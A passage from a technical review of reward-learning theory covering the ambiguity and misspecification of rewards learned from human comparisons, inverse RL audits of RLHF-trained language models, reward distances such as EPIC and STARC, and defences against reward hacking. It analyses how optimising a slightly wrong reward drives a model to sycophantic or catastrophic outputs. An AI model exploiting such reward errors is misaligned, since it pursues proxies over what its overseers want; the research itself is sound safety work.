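The argument above holds only if a chain of comparisons connects all the responses to a prompt. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, each pair has its own free constant. The difference between the two constants affects training because it determines how much probability goes to each pair. A neural reward model will still score all four responses by generalising from similar ones, but the comparisons provide no check on how it scores one pair relative to the other.

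The problem is worse for DPO. Suppose the starting model writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, that 80% of people prefer A to B, and that nobody has compared C with anything. With α = 1, DPO's loss is lowest whenever A is four times as likely as B. This is true of a model that writes A 64% of the time, B 16% and C 20%, but also of one that writes A 4%, B 1% and C 95%. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons need data covering the responses of every policy that training might reach, whereas methods that sample fresh responses during training need data covering only those of the best policy. In the second case above, sampling would show that the model now mostly writes C, and the penalty would push it back towards the starting model.

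The ambiguity also matters when scores are compared between prompts. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about cooking and 1 to an answer about tenancy law, the human choices it was trained on are no evidence that the cooking answer is better. A developer who discards every training example scoring below 2, or compares average scores by topic, is partly using the arbitrary constants. Shapira and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by centring the scores within each prompt.

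The constants can affect behaviour in a conversation because the model's response influences what the user writes next. Suppose people compare only single replies, and the learned reward adds 5 to every reply to an angry user. This does not affect comparisons between replies to the same prompt, but over a whole conversation it would reward the model for making users angry. Unlike potential shaping, arbitrary constants do not cancel over a conversation. Having people compare whole conversations that begin with the same message would remove this particular ambiguity.

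### Annotators who want different things

The third case concerns whose reward the comparisons describe. Suppose annotators judge a formal, a plain and a jokey answer. In one population, half rank them formal, plain, jokey and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, half rank them plain, formal, jokey and the other half rank them in reverse. In both populations, annotators split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same reward, and more data of this kind would not distinguish the populations. The difference matters to a developer looking for an acceptable compromise, because everybody's second choice is the plain answer in the first population and the formal answer in the second.

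Raheja and Pochhi attribute to Qin and colleagues the general result that pairwise choices do not identify the distribution of preferences when annotators differ, and that identification requires rankings of at least three responses. In the example, one ranking per person would be enough to tell the two populations apart, as would several comparisons per person if the records linked them. This is because someone who prefers formal to plain also prefers plain to jokey in the first population, but not in the second. The result therefore matters most for datasets that pool anonymous single choices.

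Such a mixture also causes misspecification. Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices usually don't, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve.

### Fitting the model to choices that do not follow it

A developer can always fit a Bradley-Terry reward, whether or not it describes the choices. Shapira and colleagues built an example with four responses to a prompt in which the user has stated a mistaken belief. Responses a and b agree with the mistake, while c and d correct it. The starting model writes them 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the pairs for comparison come from these same frequencies. With unlimited data, the best-fitting rewards are about −0.274 for a, 0.024 for b, 0.145 for c and −0.281 for d. The last column below follows from those rewards:

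| Pair | People who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 49.1% | 43% |
| a or c | 41.4% | 40% |
| a or d | 12.6% | 50% |
| b or c | 35.6% | 47% |
| b or d | 98.0% | 58% |
| c or d | 5.6% | 60% |

The fitted reward ranks c highest and d lowest, although people prefer d to c 94.4% of the time. A model trained to maximise this reward without a penalty would always write c.

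No reward could have fitted these choices, because they form a cycle, with most people preferring c to b, b to d, and d to c. The best fit instead matches average win rates, so that each response's predicted chance of beating a response drawn at random from the data equals its actual chance. If a response drawn against itself counts as a tie, that chance is 53.6% for c, 50.6% for b, 43.2% for a and 43.1% for d, the same order as the rewards. Response d does badly because half of its opponents are b, which nearly always beats it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the general result that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how it does on average against the others.

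The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to show. If all four responses had appeared equally often, the win rates would have been about 59% for b, 58% for d, 45% for c and 38% for a. Response d would have moved from last place to second with no change in anyone's preferences. When the model is wrong, the choice of pairs affects which reward one learns, whereas under a correct model it affects only how precisely one learns the reward, as long as chains of comparisons link all the responses.

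To determine whether a reward would favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues average the log odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, weighting each response by how often the starting model writes it within its group. They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups. Here the average favours agreement by 0.316, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.066. An auditor who applied this measure to the raw choices would wrongly predict that light training makes the model agree more.

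They also prove that the measure gives the right sign when it exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities for pairs with one response from each group, and every real and predicted probability for such pairs lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities stay between 20% and 80% and the average error is two percentage points, the threshold is 0.125, which many real preferences would exceed. In the four-response example, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the threshold is about 8.8 and the theorem does not guarantee the right sign. The example has an unusually strong cycle, with two of its three majorities above 94%. It shows that a reversal can happen, but learning how often requires data on real comparisons.

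### Cycles and richer reward models

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators have firm rankings of three responses: y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃, y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁, and y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂. Two thirds of them prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. The log odds around this cycle add up to 3 ln 2, about 2.08, whereas the reward gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. The best available reward assigns the same value to all three responses.

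Dong and colleagues use choices with these proportions to introduce an argument about a reward model's features. A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes a score from it. Two responses with the same representation must therefore get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss, its average log loss beyond that of a perfect predictor, is exactly the sum of two parts. The first comes from giving the same representation to responses that people treat differently. The second measures how far the choices are from fitting any single score once responses with the same representation are grouped together.

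A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates responses whose cycles were previously hidden. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on both parts and conclude that the smallest and largest representations can both be worse than one of intermediate size.

The decomposition is sound, but it does not establish the conclusion on its own. In the example, a representation that merges y₁ and y₃ makes every comparison look like a tie, so all of the loss comes from merging. If the representation separates all three responses, all of the loss comes from the cycle instead. The lowest achievable total loss is the same in both cases, about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses.

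Dong and colleagues assume that a richer representation keeps every distinction the poorer one makes. Any score computed from the poorer representation can then also be computed from the richer one, so with unlimited data and a free choice of scoring function, switching to the richer one cannot make the best total worse. Their lower bound is consistent with this because it covers only rewards whose predicted probabilities stay within certain limits. Those limits change with the representation, so a reward within the limits for the poorer representation may fall outside them for the richer one.

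Dong and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. Total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Under their nesting assumption, that pattern would have to come from limited data, a restricted scoring function or imperfect training. Those are real constraints, so the practical advice may well hold. But the cycles only set a minimum loss that no representation can get below, and don't by themselves make a richer reward model worse.

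### Does a small error multiply the data required?

Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, makes a much more dramatic claim about how many comparisons are needed to rank n items whose rewards differ by at least Δ. When the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, Guo gives a requirement proportional to n log n/Δ². When real choice probabilities differ from the model's by up to γ, the stated requirement rises to at least the order of n²/γ², however small γ is. Guo assumes that the learner sees random pairs and that an adversary picks the worst deviations of size γ.

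Oddly, the formula requires more data as the model's error γ shrinks, and the requirement grows without limit as γ approaches zero. This cannot be right for small errors, because a learner could ignore the model, compare every pair many times and go by the majority. With Δ = 0.05, the Bradley-Terry model gives the better of two neighbouring items a 51.25% chance of winning, so if γ is 0.0001, its real chance is at least 51.24%. For 100 items, about 190 million comparisons would then be enough to get every pair right with 95% confidence. Making γ ten times smaller would hardly change that number, but it would multiply Guo's bound by 100.

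The theorem's proof sketch has a related problem. It bounds the information in each useful comparison by a quantity proportional to Δ²/γ² for small γ. Dividing the required information by this bound gives a rate proportional to n²γ²/Δ², which rises with γ and vanishes as the model becomes accurate. So the sketch seems to support a gradual increase rather than a jump.

A weaker version of the idea holds. The Bradley-Terry model lets a learner infer from A beating B and B beating C roughly how A would do against C. A learner that can't trust this inference has to compare pairs directly, and the number of pairs grows as n². In Guo's simulations, an error of 0.01 raised the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items, and about 20-fold for 500 items. These increases are large for such a small error, but they depend on the adversarial noise and the random choice of pairs, and they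 do not establish a discontinuity. They also do not carry over directly to language models, which have too many possible responses for anyone to compare every pair.

### Accurate on average, harmful when optimised

Even when the model of human choice is right and data are plentiful, the learned reward will have some errors, and training favours behaviour whose reward is overestimated. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that for a given distribution of training data, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, a reward model can meet that level on some realistic data distributions and still produce a policy with high regret. The paper finds that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

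A small example shows how both results can hold. A starting model writes good, ordinary and bad responses, and the reward model is right about everything except the bad one, which it overrates by 2:

| | Good | Ordinary | Bad | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Starting model | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| Trained, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
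| Trained, α = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| Trained, α = 0.5 | 23% | 75% | 1.7% | 0.61 |

The learned reward has an average error of only 0.002 on responses from the starting model, but training without a penalty still produces the worst possible policy, because it moves all the probability to the one response where the learned reward is wrong. A weak penalty hardly helps. A stronger penalty keeps the bad response rare and lets training improve on the starting model, though by less than a correct reward would allow.

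If the average error were below 0.0001, the reward model could overrate the bad response by at most 0.1, which would do no harm. But if the starting model wrote the bad response only once in a million times, the reward model could overrate it by up to 100 with the same average error. A test score on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows how rare the worst responses are in the test data.

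This is a milder form of the problem of responses that are never compared. With perfect data, the rare response would eventually receive its correct reward, but a reward model trained on a finite amount may have too few examples to score it correctly. The training that follows can then make the rare response common. Fluri and colleagues also give conditions on the training distribution that rule out high regret at a fixed level of error.

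### Inferring the reward of a trained language model

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be applied with a language model as the demonstrator. A model trained with RLHF has, in principle, a reward that produced its policy, so an auditor might try to recover that reward from the model's responses. Unlike in studies of people, an experimenter who trains the model knows the true reward and can check the answer.

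The ideal case is unusually favourable. Take one response from the trained model and one from the starting model, both to the same prompt, and forget which is which. From the formula for the optimal policy, the odds that y₁ is the trained model's response are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the reward divided by α. So if training reached its optimum, an auditor can treat the trained model's response as the preferred one in each pair and recover the reward up to scale and a constant per prompt. An auditor who could see both models' probabilities would not need to fit anything. Real training stops short of the optimum, and auditors with limited samples have to assume a simple form for the reward, so ambiguity and misspecification are both problems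 again.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the ambiguity instead of choosing one reward. They trained language models with RLHF to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward, and collected pairs of short continuations from before and after training. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text. They started with a broad distribution over the weights and updated it with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. They approximated the result with an independent normal distribution for each weight. A wide distribution means that many rewards still fit the data. They split the data into five rounds and started each round from the result of the previous one.

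The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. On toxicity, the inferred reward gave the trained model's response the higher score in about 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, with a helpfulness score as the true reward, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models.

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B on toxicity, it fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 76% and 75%, so accuracy cannot measure ambiguity. This model has 2,048 features, so the typical variance of a weight fell from about 0.91 to 0.65, a moderate narrowing. Bou and colleagues also take the 8-billion-parameter model's figure of −1,285 as a sign that larger models have better-identified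 rewards. But that model has 4,096 features, and its typical variance is about 0.73, slightly larger than the smaller model's 0.65.

The cause of the narrowing is also unclear. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive at once or in five parts, so if the single round used all the data, the difference must come from the approximation. If it used only part of the data, the difference is partly due to the later rounds having more. In either case, a narrow distribution need not be centred on the truth, because a Bayesian observer with the wrong model usually still grows more confident as data accumulate.

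Training language models on the inferred rewards provides more useful evidence. With the reward from the first round, Llama-3.2-1B learned to avoid toxicity by writing fragments that barely made sense. With the rewards from the second to fifth rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The first-round reward was also inferred from the least data and was less accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ambiguity, but it does show that the later rewards were good enough to optimise in this setting.

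Bou and colleagues also used the spread of the distribution to flag text where the inferred reward might be unreliable. When they inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts, the spread separated the affected responses from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. The spread was also almost perfectly correlated with how far a text's features lay from the training data, but this is nearly automatic, because under their approximation the variance of a weighted sum grows with the squares of the features. The method is therefore a reasonable detector of unfamiliar text, but it does not test whether the stated uncertainty is correct.

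### Learning from the hardest pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, claim to reduce the ambiguity itself. Their failure-aware IRL gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. The ordinary algorithm requires the trained model's response to outscore the other response in the pair by some margin, and failure-aware IRL requires a larger margin for the difficult pairs. They prove that this strictly shrinks the set of rewards that fit.

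The theorem is true, but it does not remove the important ambiguity, which is how to rank the responses. Suppose the ordinary margin is 0.8 and the stricter one is 1.6. If a reward meets the ordinary margin on all pairs, doubling its weights gives a reward that meets the stricter one. The doubled reward ranks every response as before, so every ranking that fitted the original constraints still fits the new ones. The stricter margin excludes only scaled-down versions of rewards that remain in the set. Limiting the size of the weights would let the stricter margin rule out some rankings, but the margin could then also exclude the true reward, since two responses with nearly equal scores may really be about equally good.

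The experiments used four models from three families, with 135 million to 410 million parameters, and 20,000 pairs for each family. The table gives the results for the largest model, Pythia-410M. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates the two kinds of response, and higher is better. The STARC distance to the true reward runs from 0 to 2 in this version, and lower is better:

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
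|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware with toxicity labels, maximum margin | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware with toxicity labels, maximum entropy | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware without labels, maximum margin | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware without labels, maximum entropy | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

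Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, but in their figures it has the highest, which means it is furthest from the true reward even though it is the best classifier. One would expect this if the method forces near-ties apart, which sharpens the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text but distorts the values on either side. The version that comes closer to the true reward uses true toxicity labels to find its difficult cases, and an auditor of an unknown model would not have those labels.

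Patel and colleagues also retrained SmolLM2-360M on the inferred rewards. Toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The new method was clearly better for reducing toxicity, but an auditor who wants to know what a model is optimising needs a reward that is accurate about more than the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text. The method improved that broader accuracy only when it was given some information about the true reward.

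## Evidence on who has used the results

Patel and colleagues scored their inferred rewards with STARC distance, so researchers have applied at least one tool from the theory to language models. Uptake can mean that an author cites a result, that a researcher applies a tool to their own problem, or that a developer trains or deploys a system differently because of the theory. Citations are easy to find, and some researchers apply the reward distances, mostly in robotics. None of the papers, surveys and agendas discussed here describes a developer changing a training run or a release because of a theorem. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company would be more likely to record such a decision in internal notes or a new model's system card than in a research paper.

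### How many people work on the theory

In February 2025, near the end of his doctorate at Oxford, Joar Skalse wrote that the theory was proving tractable but few people were working on it. He thought that with a bit more attention, the field could have something like a mathematical theory of outer alignment within one to three years. Outer alignment means giving an AI system a goal that matches what people want. He also expected to leave the area for at least two years to work on methods for guaranteeing AI safety. Skalse and a few co-authors had produced most of the theorems on misspecification, so his departure alone was a large loss to the field.

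An annual review of technical AI safety gives a rough sense of proportion. The reviewers went through papers and forum posts from the year to November 2025 and sorted about 700 of them by research agenda. These are some of their counts:

| Agenda | Listed outputs |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to find faults | 57 |
| Sparse coding, which looks for concepts inside a network | 44 |
| Tests of what models can do | 34 |
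| Control of models that may be working against their developers | 22 |
| Adjusting models after pretraining | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 11 |
| Assistance games, in which an AI learns a person's preferences while helping them | 5 |

Reinforcement learning safety includes reward learning, specification gaming and systems that learn the wrong goal in training, so work on ambiguity and misspecification can account for only some of the 11.

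The difference in staffing is probably much larger. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work on what they call iterative alignment (improving a model by optimising its outputs), most of them in the post-training teams of AI companies. The review lists only 16 research outputs for the post-training part of this work, hardly more than for reinforcement learning safety. Company teams publish little of what they do, so a count of papers misses most of the imbalance.

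All these figures are approximate. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and described their staffing estimate as holding "in some sense". A reader whose organisation appeared in the review reported that three titles listed under its agenda were invented, although the links were correct. The reader also said that a critique listed there did not exist, suspected that a language model had introduced the errors, and could not tell how many other entries had the same fault. Such errors could easily change a count of 5 or 11, but they wouldn't bring it close to 500 staff.

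### Public research agendas

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes lists of problems that it wants researchers to work on through its Alignment Project. One of these lists, *Learning Theory*, covers the identifiability of rewards in its material on specification error and reward hacking, but not in its section on scalable oversight, which concerns supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well.

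In AISI's version of the problem, the true reward R\* depends on a hidden state of the world, because people care about things like suffering and biodiversity that no sensor records directly. The agent sees only partial observations and perhaps a few labels, such as comparisons or occasional scores. AISI asks when such data identify R\*, and how much data it takes to learn R\* to a given accuracy. When the data cannot identify R\*, AISI asks whether the data at least give lower and upper bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

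The theorems in earlier sections mostly assume that the observer can see the state, so they do not answer these questions, but they do settle some simpler cases. If behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, a single numerical score would determine the constant. If potential shaping is possible, behaviour does not bound the reward for any step, so any bounds would have to come from the labels or from a prior limit on the size of rewards.

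Skalse put the extension to partly observed environments first in his list of open problems, so AISI is asking for much the same next step. However, the agenda cites only one of his papers, a 2022 paper on reward hacking. AISI also asks when a learned reward is reliable under partial observation and misspecified priors, and says it knows of no prior work on that question. This may be correct as worded, but a researcher working from this page alone would find no reference to the theorems on the fully observed case.

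The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, paid for a paper on a closely related question. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurately an agent must share human values before it is safe to let it optimise the world. In their simplest model, training guarantees that the agent values all but a small fraction of outcomes exactly as people do. They prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, disagreement about a single outcome is enough for disaster, because the agent may value most highly the outcome people like least.

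Their example is a railway junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser with the agent's values would crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, the 2022 paper on reward hacking, and a paper by Skalse and Abate on goals that ordinary reward functions cannot express. They do not cite the theorems on identifiability or misspecified behavioural models, although those theorems also concern small errors with large consequences.

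Applying STARC distance to their example shows how the two lines of work could inform each other. If we treat the junction as a single choice among four actions, the distance between the agent's values and the human ones is about 0.75, which is a clear warning. Now suppose there are 1,000 outcomes with human values spaced evenly from 0 to 0.999, and the agent is wrong only about the worst one, which it values at 1. The distance falls to about 0.05, but the agent still ranks the worst outcome highest. The STARC guarantee still holds, but its constant U must be at least 18 here, so a developer who knew only the distance could not tell whether the reward was close enough.

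Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they acknowledge that their results do not show how often training would produce one. Most of the theorems on misspecification have the same limitation.

### Who cites and uses the distances

Methods for measuring the distance between reward functions have spread further than the rest of the theory. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, which introduced the first of these methods, EPIC, lists Shane Legg of DeepMind and Jan Leike of OpenAI alongside Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Its code is public. Gleave also co-wrote *STARC*, which the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI includes among its research. Researchers at leading laboratories helped to invent EPIC, but this does not show that the laboratories use it to check their own models.

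Two surveys from 2025 cover the distances between reward functions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes EPIC, the dynamics-aware distance (DARD) and STARC, and correctly reports that STARC gives both upper and lower bounds on the loss in performance. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* lists the same three as ways of evaluating the reward models used in RLHF. It describes STARC as preserving EPIC's theoretical properties while adding flexibility, but leaves out the main reason for STARC, which is that it provides guarantees that EPIC lacks.

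The distances are hard to apply to language models, even for people who have read about them. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends them for datasets that contain the true rewards, because one can then evaluate a reward model without training a policy, but developers of language models rarely have such data.

They can still compare two reward models with each other. For single replies, putting a reward into standard form mostly means subtracting each prompt's average score, which removes the free constant. Here are two models' scores for four answers:

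| | Cooking, first answer | Cooking, second answer | Tenancy law, first answer | Tenancy law, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, raw | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model Y, raw | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Either model, centred | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The raw scores have a correlation of −0.79, so the models appear to disagree strongly. After centring, the scores are identical, and training on either set would have the same effect. A team that centres its scores by prompt, as Shapira and colleagues do, is using the basic idea of EPIC and STARC whether or not it has read the papers. Searching for those names will therefore miss some uses of the idea.

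Most of the open use is in robotics, where researchers often have a hand-written reward to compare against. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies vision-language models that serve as reward functions. In every environment tested, fine-tuning brought their rewards substantially closer to the true ones, as measured by the EPIC distance. EPIC was designed to ignore shaping, which can make a policy easier to train without making the reward more accurate, so the paper takes this as a sign that the reward itself improved.

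*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested four methods that repeatedly propose a reward function, train a policy on it and revise the reward. The study ran each method on ten robot-arm tasks and four simulated movement tasks, with ten random seeds and five rounds of revision. After each round, it measured the EPIC distance between the best reward so far and the task's reference reward. The policies improved over the rounds, but the rewards did not get closer to the reference. The correlation between this distance and policy performance was close to zero, at −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, although it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on some individual tasks.

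Gleave and colleagues had found that EPIC distance predicted how well trained policies would do. The two findings are compatible because a small enough distance guarantees that the best policy for one reward does well under the other, but that policy can also do well when the distance is large. In the two-state world, for example, the original reward and the arrival reward are 0.30 apart and have the same best policy. The study also measured distance only over steps that a competent policy takes, which leaves out many of the mistakes that a reward has to discourage early in training.

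People who design rewards use them to raise a benchmark score, so they have little reason to compute EPIC distance if it doesn't predict that score. The distance is more useful for finding out what a person or a trained model values, which far fewer people in industry are trying to do.

The available data also limit where one can use the distances. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* tested several of them with only some of the possible transitions, on pairs of rewards that differ only by shaping and so should have a distance of zero. EPIC and DARD perform poorly here because their designers assumed that the data would cover most of the environment. The paper proposes another distance for sparse data.

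### Readers outside alignment

Machine-learning theorists have made the most direct use of the work on identifiability. Rolland and colleagues turned Cao and colleagues' condition into a calculation, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then showed where that calculation fails with limited data. In both cases the earlier work was more than cited, because it changed what the later researchers tried to prove, but this use is still confined to theorists.

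Economists had less need of the new results because they already had their own. Kang proves that dynamic discrete choice, the economists' framework, and entropy-regularised IRL are the same model. In the economists' version, a person always picks the action that is best for them at that moment, but each action's value includes a random shock that only the person can see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and the standard scale, the choice probabilities equal those of the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1.

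The proof compares what a state is worth in each version. With shocks, the expected value of the best action is

$$\log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)\big)$$

The same expression gives the highest sum of expected value and entropy that a person can reach by randomising. The two versions therefore give every state the same value, and so give every action the same value and probability. In the two-state world, a person who leaves A 67% of the time might be randomising on purpose or reacting to passing moods, and an observer could not tell which from behaviour alone.

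Kang traces the classical identification result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Economists had therefore been fixing a reference action to settle the ambiguity for almost 20 years before Cao and colleagues' paper. If economists rarely cite that paper, it would not mean that they ignore the problem.

Transport researchers have also learned much of the lesson from older sources. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and plan their days, using a literature search updated in August 2026. They warn that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict how drivers will respond to a toll or a road closure. They cite work by Ng and colleagues from 1999 and 2000 for the point that several rewards can fit the same behaviour.

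Tran and colleagues use the running example of a parent who takes a child to school, goes on to work and shops on the way home. If the parent avoids a toll road, the reason might be the price, the school's deadline, the lack of a car, poor information, a gap in the GPS record or congestion caused by other drivers. A flexible reward model can represent all six as part of the reward and still fit the data. Tran and colleagues recommend modelling each kind of cause separately. For instance, road connections belong in the description of the environment, and GPS errors in a model of how the data were recorded. A legal ban on a turn should remove that turn from the available options, because modelling the ban as a strong dislike would give wrong predictions if the ban were lifted.

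One can follow this practical advice about misspecification without knowing any of the recent theorems. But Tran and colleagues find little evidence from real interventions or from transfer between road networks, so even in a field where researchers take the problem seriously, few studies have tested whether the learned rewards remain valid when conditions change.

### Why laboratories might not use the theory

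Most of the theorems apply only to finite sets of states and actions. This may put off engineers who work with large models, but it seems a weak explanation. Roboticists compute EPIC in continuous environments by sampling. The finiteness assumption holds for language models, since there are only finitely many replies of a given length. However, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 replies of 20 tokens, so any method that depends on covering the space of replies will fail in practice.

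A better explanation is that the theory does not tell developers much about what to do. Knowing that no standard model tolerates an error in the discount factor, for example, does not help a developer decide what to train. Skalse points to one result developers can act on, a criterion for how far they can safely optimise an imperfect reward. It depends on the angle between the learned reward and the true one, measured after removing the parts of each that affect no choice. In the standard version of STARC, the distance between the two rewards is the sine of half that angle. Changing a policy moves its discounted step counts in some direction. If the two rewards are at most θ degrees apart, any change within 90 − θ degrees of the learned reward's direction also increases the true reward.

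In the example with 1,000 outcomes, the two sets of values are about 6.3 degrees apart, so every change within 83.7 degrees is safe. An agent that starts by choosing at random can safely shift probability towards each outcome in proportion to how far its score is above average. This raises the average human value from 0.50 to about 0.67 before the probability of some outcome reaches zero. A jump straight to the top-scoring outcome, which is the disastrous one, fails the criterion because its angle is 86.9 degrees. A jump to the outcome that people like best also fails, because it has almost the same angle and the two jumps can't be distinguished using the learned reward.

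The criterion is therefore a real prescription, but following it gives up much of the possible gain. It also requires an upper limit on the distance to the true reward. Skalse suggests that one might estimate this limit from the number of training samples, among other things, but more samples would not reduce the error from a wrong model of how people choose.

The simplest explanation is that laboratories train language models on comparisons, while most of the theory of misspecification is about IRL. Skalse listed the robustness of RLHF as an open problem that he had analysed much less. He expected one case to be straightforward. If people compare whole paths through a deterministic environment, an algorithm that needs the full ranking of policies should tolerate only one kind of error, a wrong assumption about how reliably people choose. This would match the result for Boltzmann-rational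 demonstrators, so extending the theory to RLHF may well produce more negative results.

A negative result about IRL should also lead to low adoption. Skalse wrote that if the error in the reward is not roughly proportional to the error in the behavioural model, we should probably give up on IRL. A laboratory that has never used IRL is acting consistently with that advice, though probably for other reasons. Counting users therefore cannot measure the influence of a theorem whose main implication is that people should avoid IRL.

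### Skalse's case for the research

Skalse said that people sometimes asked him whether language models had made reinforcement learning outdated. He replied that the term refers to both a set of algorithms and a type of problem, and that his results are about the problem. Any system that makes a series of decisions in pursuit of a goal faces that problem, however its developers trained it.

His main argument is that optimising a reward is the only way to give an AI system a goal that is not limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves. To invent new strategies and outclass every human player, it has to optimise something like a reward. In early 2025 he thought language models mainly automated things people could already do, and he expected rewards to become important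 again once developers wanted more than that.

This is a good argument that rewards matter, but it supports the theory of inferring them less directly. Nobody has to infer the reward in chess, because the rules define winning, or in any other task with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers can exceed human performance on these tasks without learning anything about human preferences. They need an inferred reward when the goal is something like good medical advice or a fair policy, where people know roughly what they want but can't write it down as a rule. How far Skalse's argument supports reward learning therefore depends on how much of what people want from AI can't be written down this way.

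He had separate reasons for concentrating on IRL. It can learn from ordinary behaviour that nobody has labelled, which makes far more data available than for RLHF. Some proposals for safe AI also depend on it. He also thought hard problems lead to deeper progress because researchers cannot solve them with shortcuts. Reasoning about which rewards could have produced a policy overlaps heavily with reasoning about which policies a reward will produce, so results about IRL can be useful even if nobody uses IRL. STARC supports this last point because researchers can apply it to a reward from any source.

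Skalse also wants quantitative safety guarantees that rest on assumptions others can inspect. He considers purely empirical methods inadequate for very powerful systems. When a reward is inferred from people, one of those assumptions must be a behavioural model. Others can criticise the model if it is stated openly, but the guarantee still doesn't apply if the model is wrong.

One reader doubted that the research tackled outer alignment in the sense of coming close to solving it, and saw it as contributing to more pragmatic attempts. Skalse replied that he did mean it in that sense. He expected the research either to establish how some form of reward learning can solve outer alignment in practice, and prove that the method works, or to explain precisely why none can. He accepted that the research does little for inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal it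 was given, and that inner alignment might be the bigger problem.

### The same lessons from practice

Practitioners may also have learned about imperfect rewards by watching models exploit them. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested a new defence against reward hacking on four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared the defence with six earlier ways of making reward models harder to exploit, so practitioners already had several remedies by 2025.

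Three of the six use an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that score the same response. One takes the average score, one takes the lowest, and one lowers the average when the models disagree. Suppose three models each score an ordinary response 2, but score a strange one 8, 1 and 0. The strange response has the higher average, 3 to 2, but the ordinary one has the higher lowest score, 2 to 0. Skalse proposed a rule much like taking the lowest score for combining several doubtful sources of information about a person's preferences. It chooses the policy whose worst result across the sources is best.

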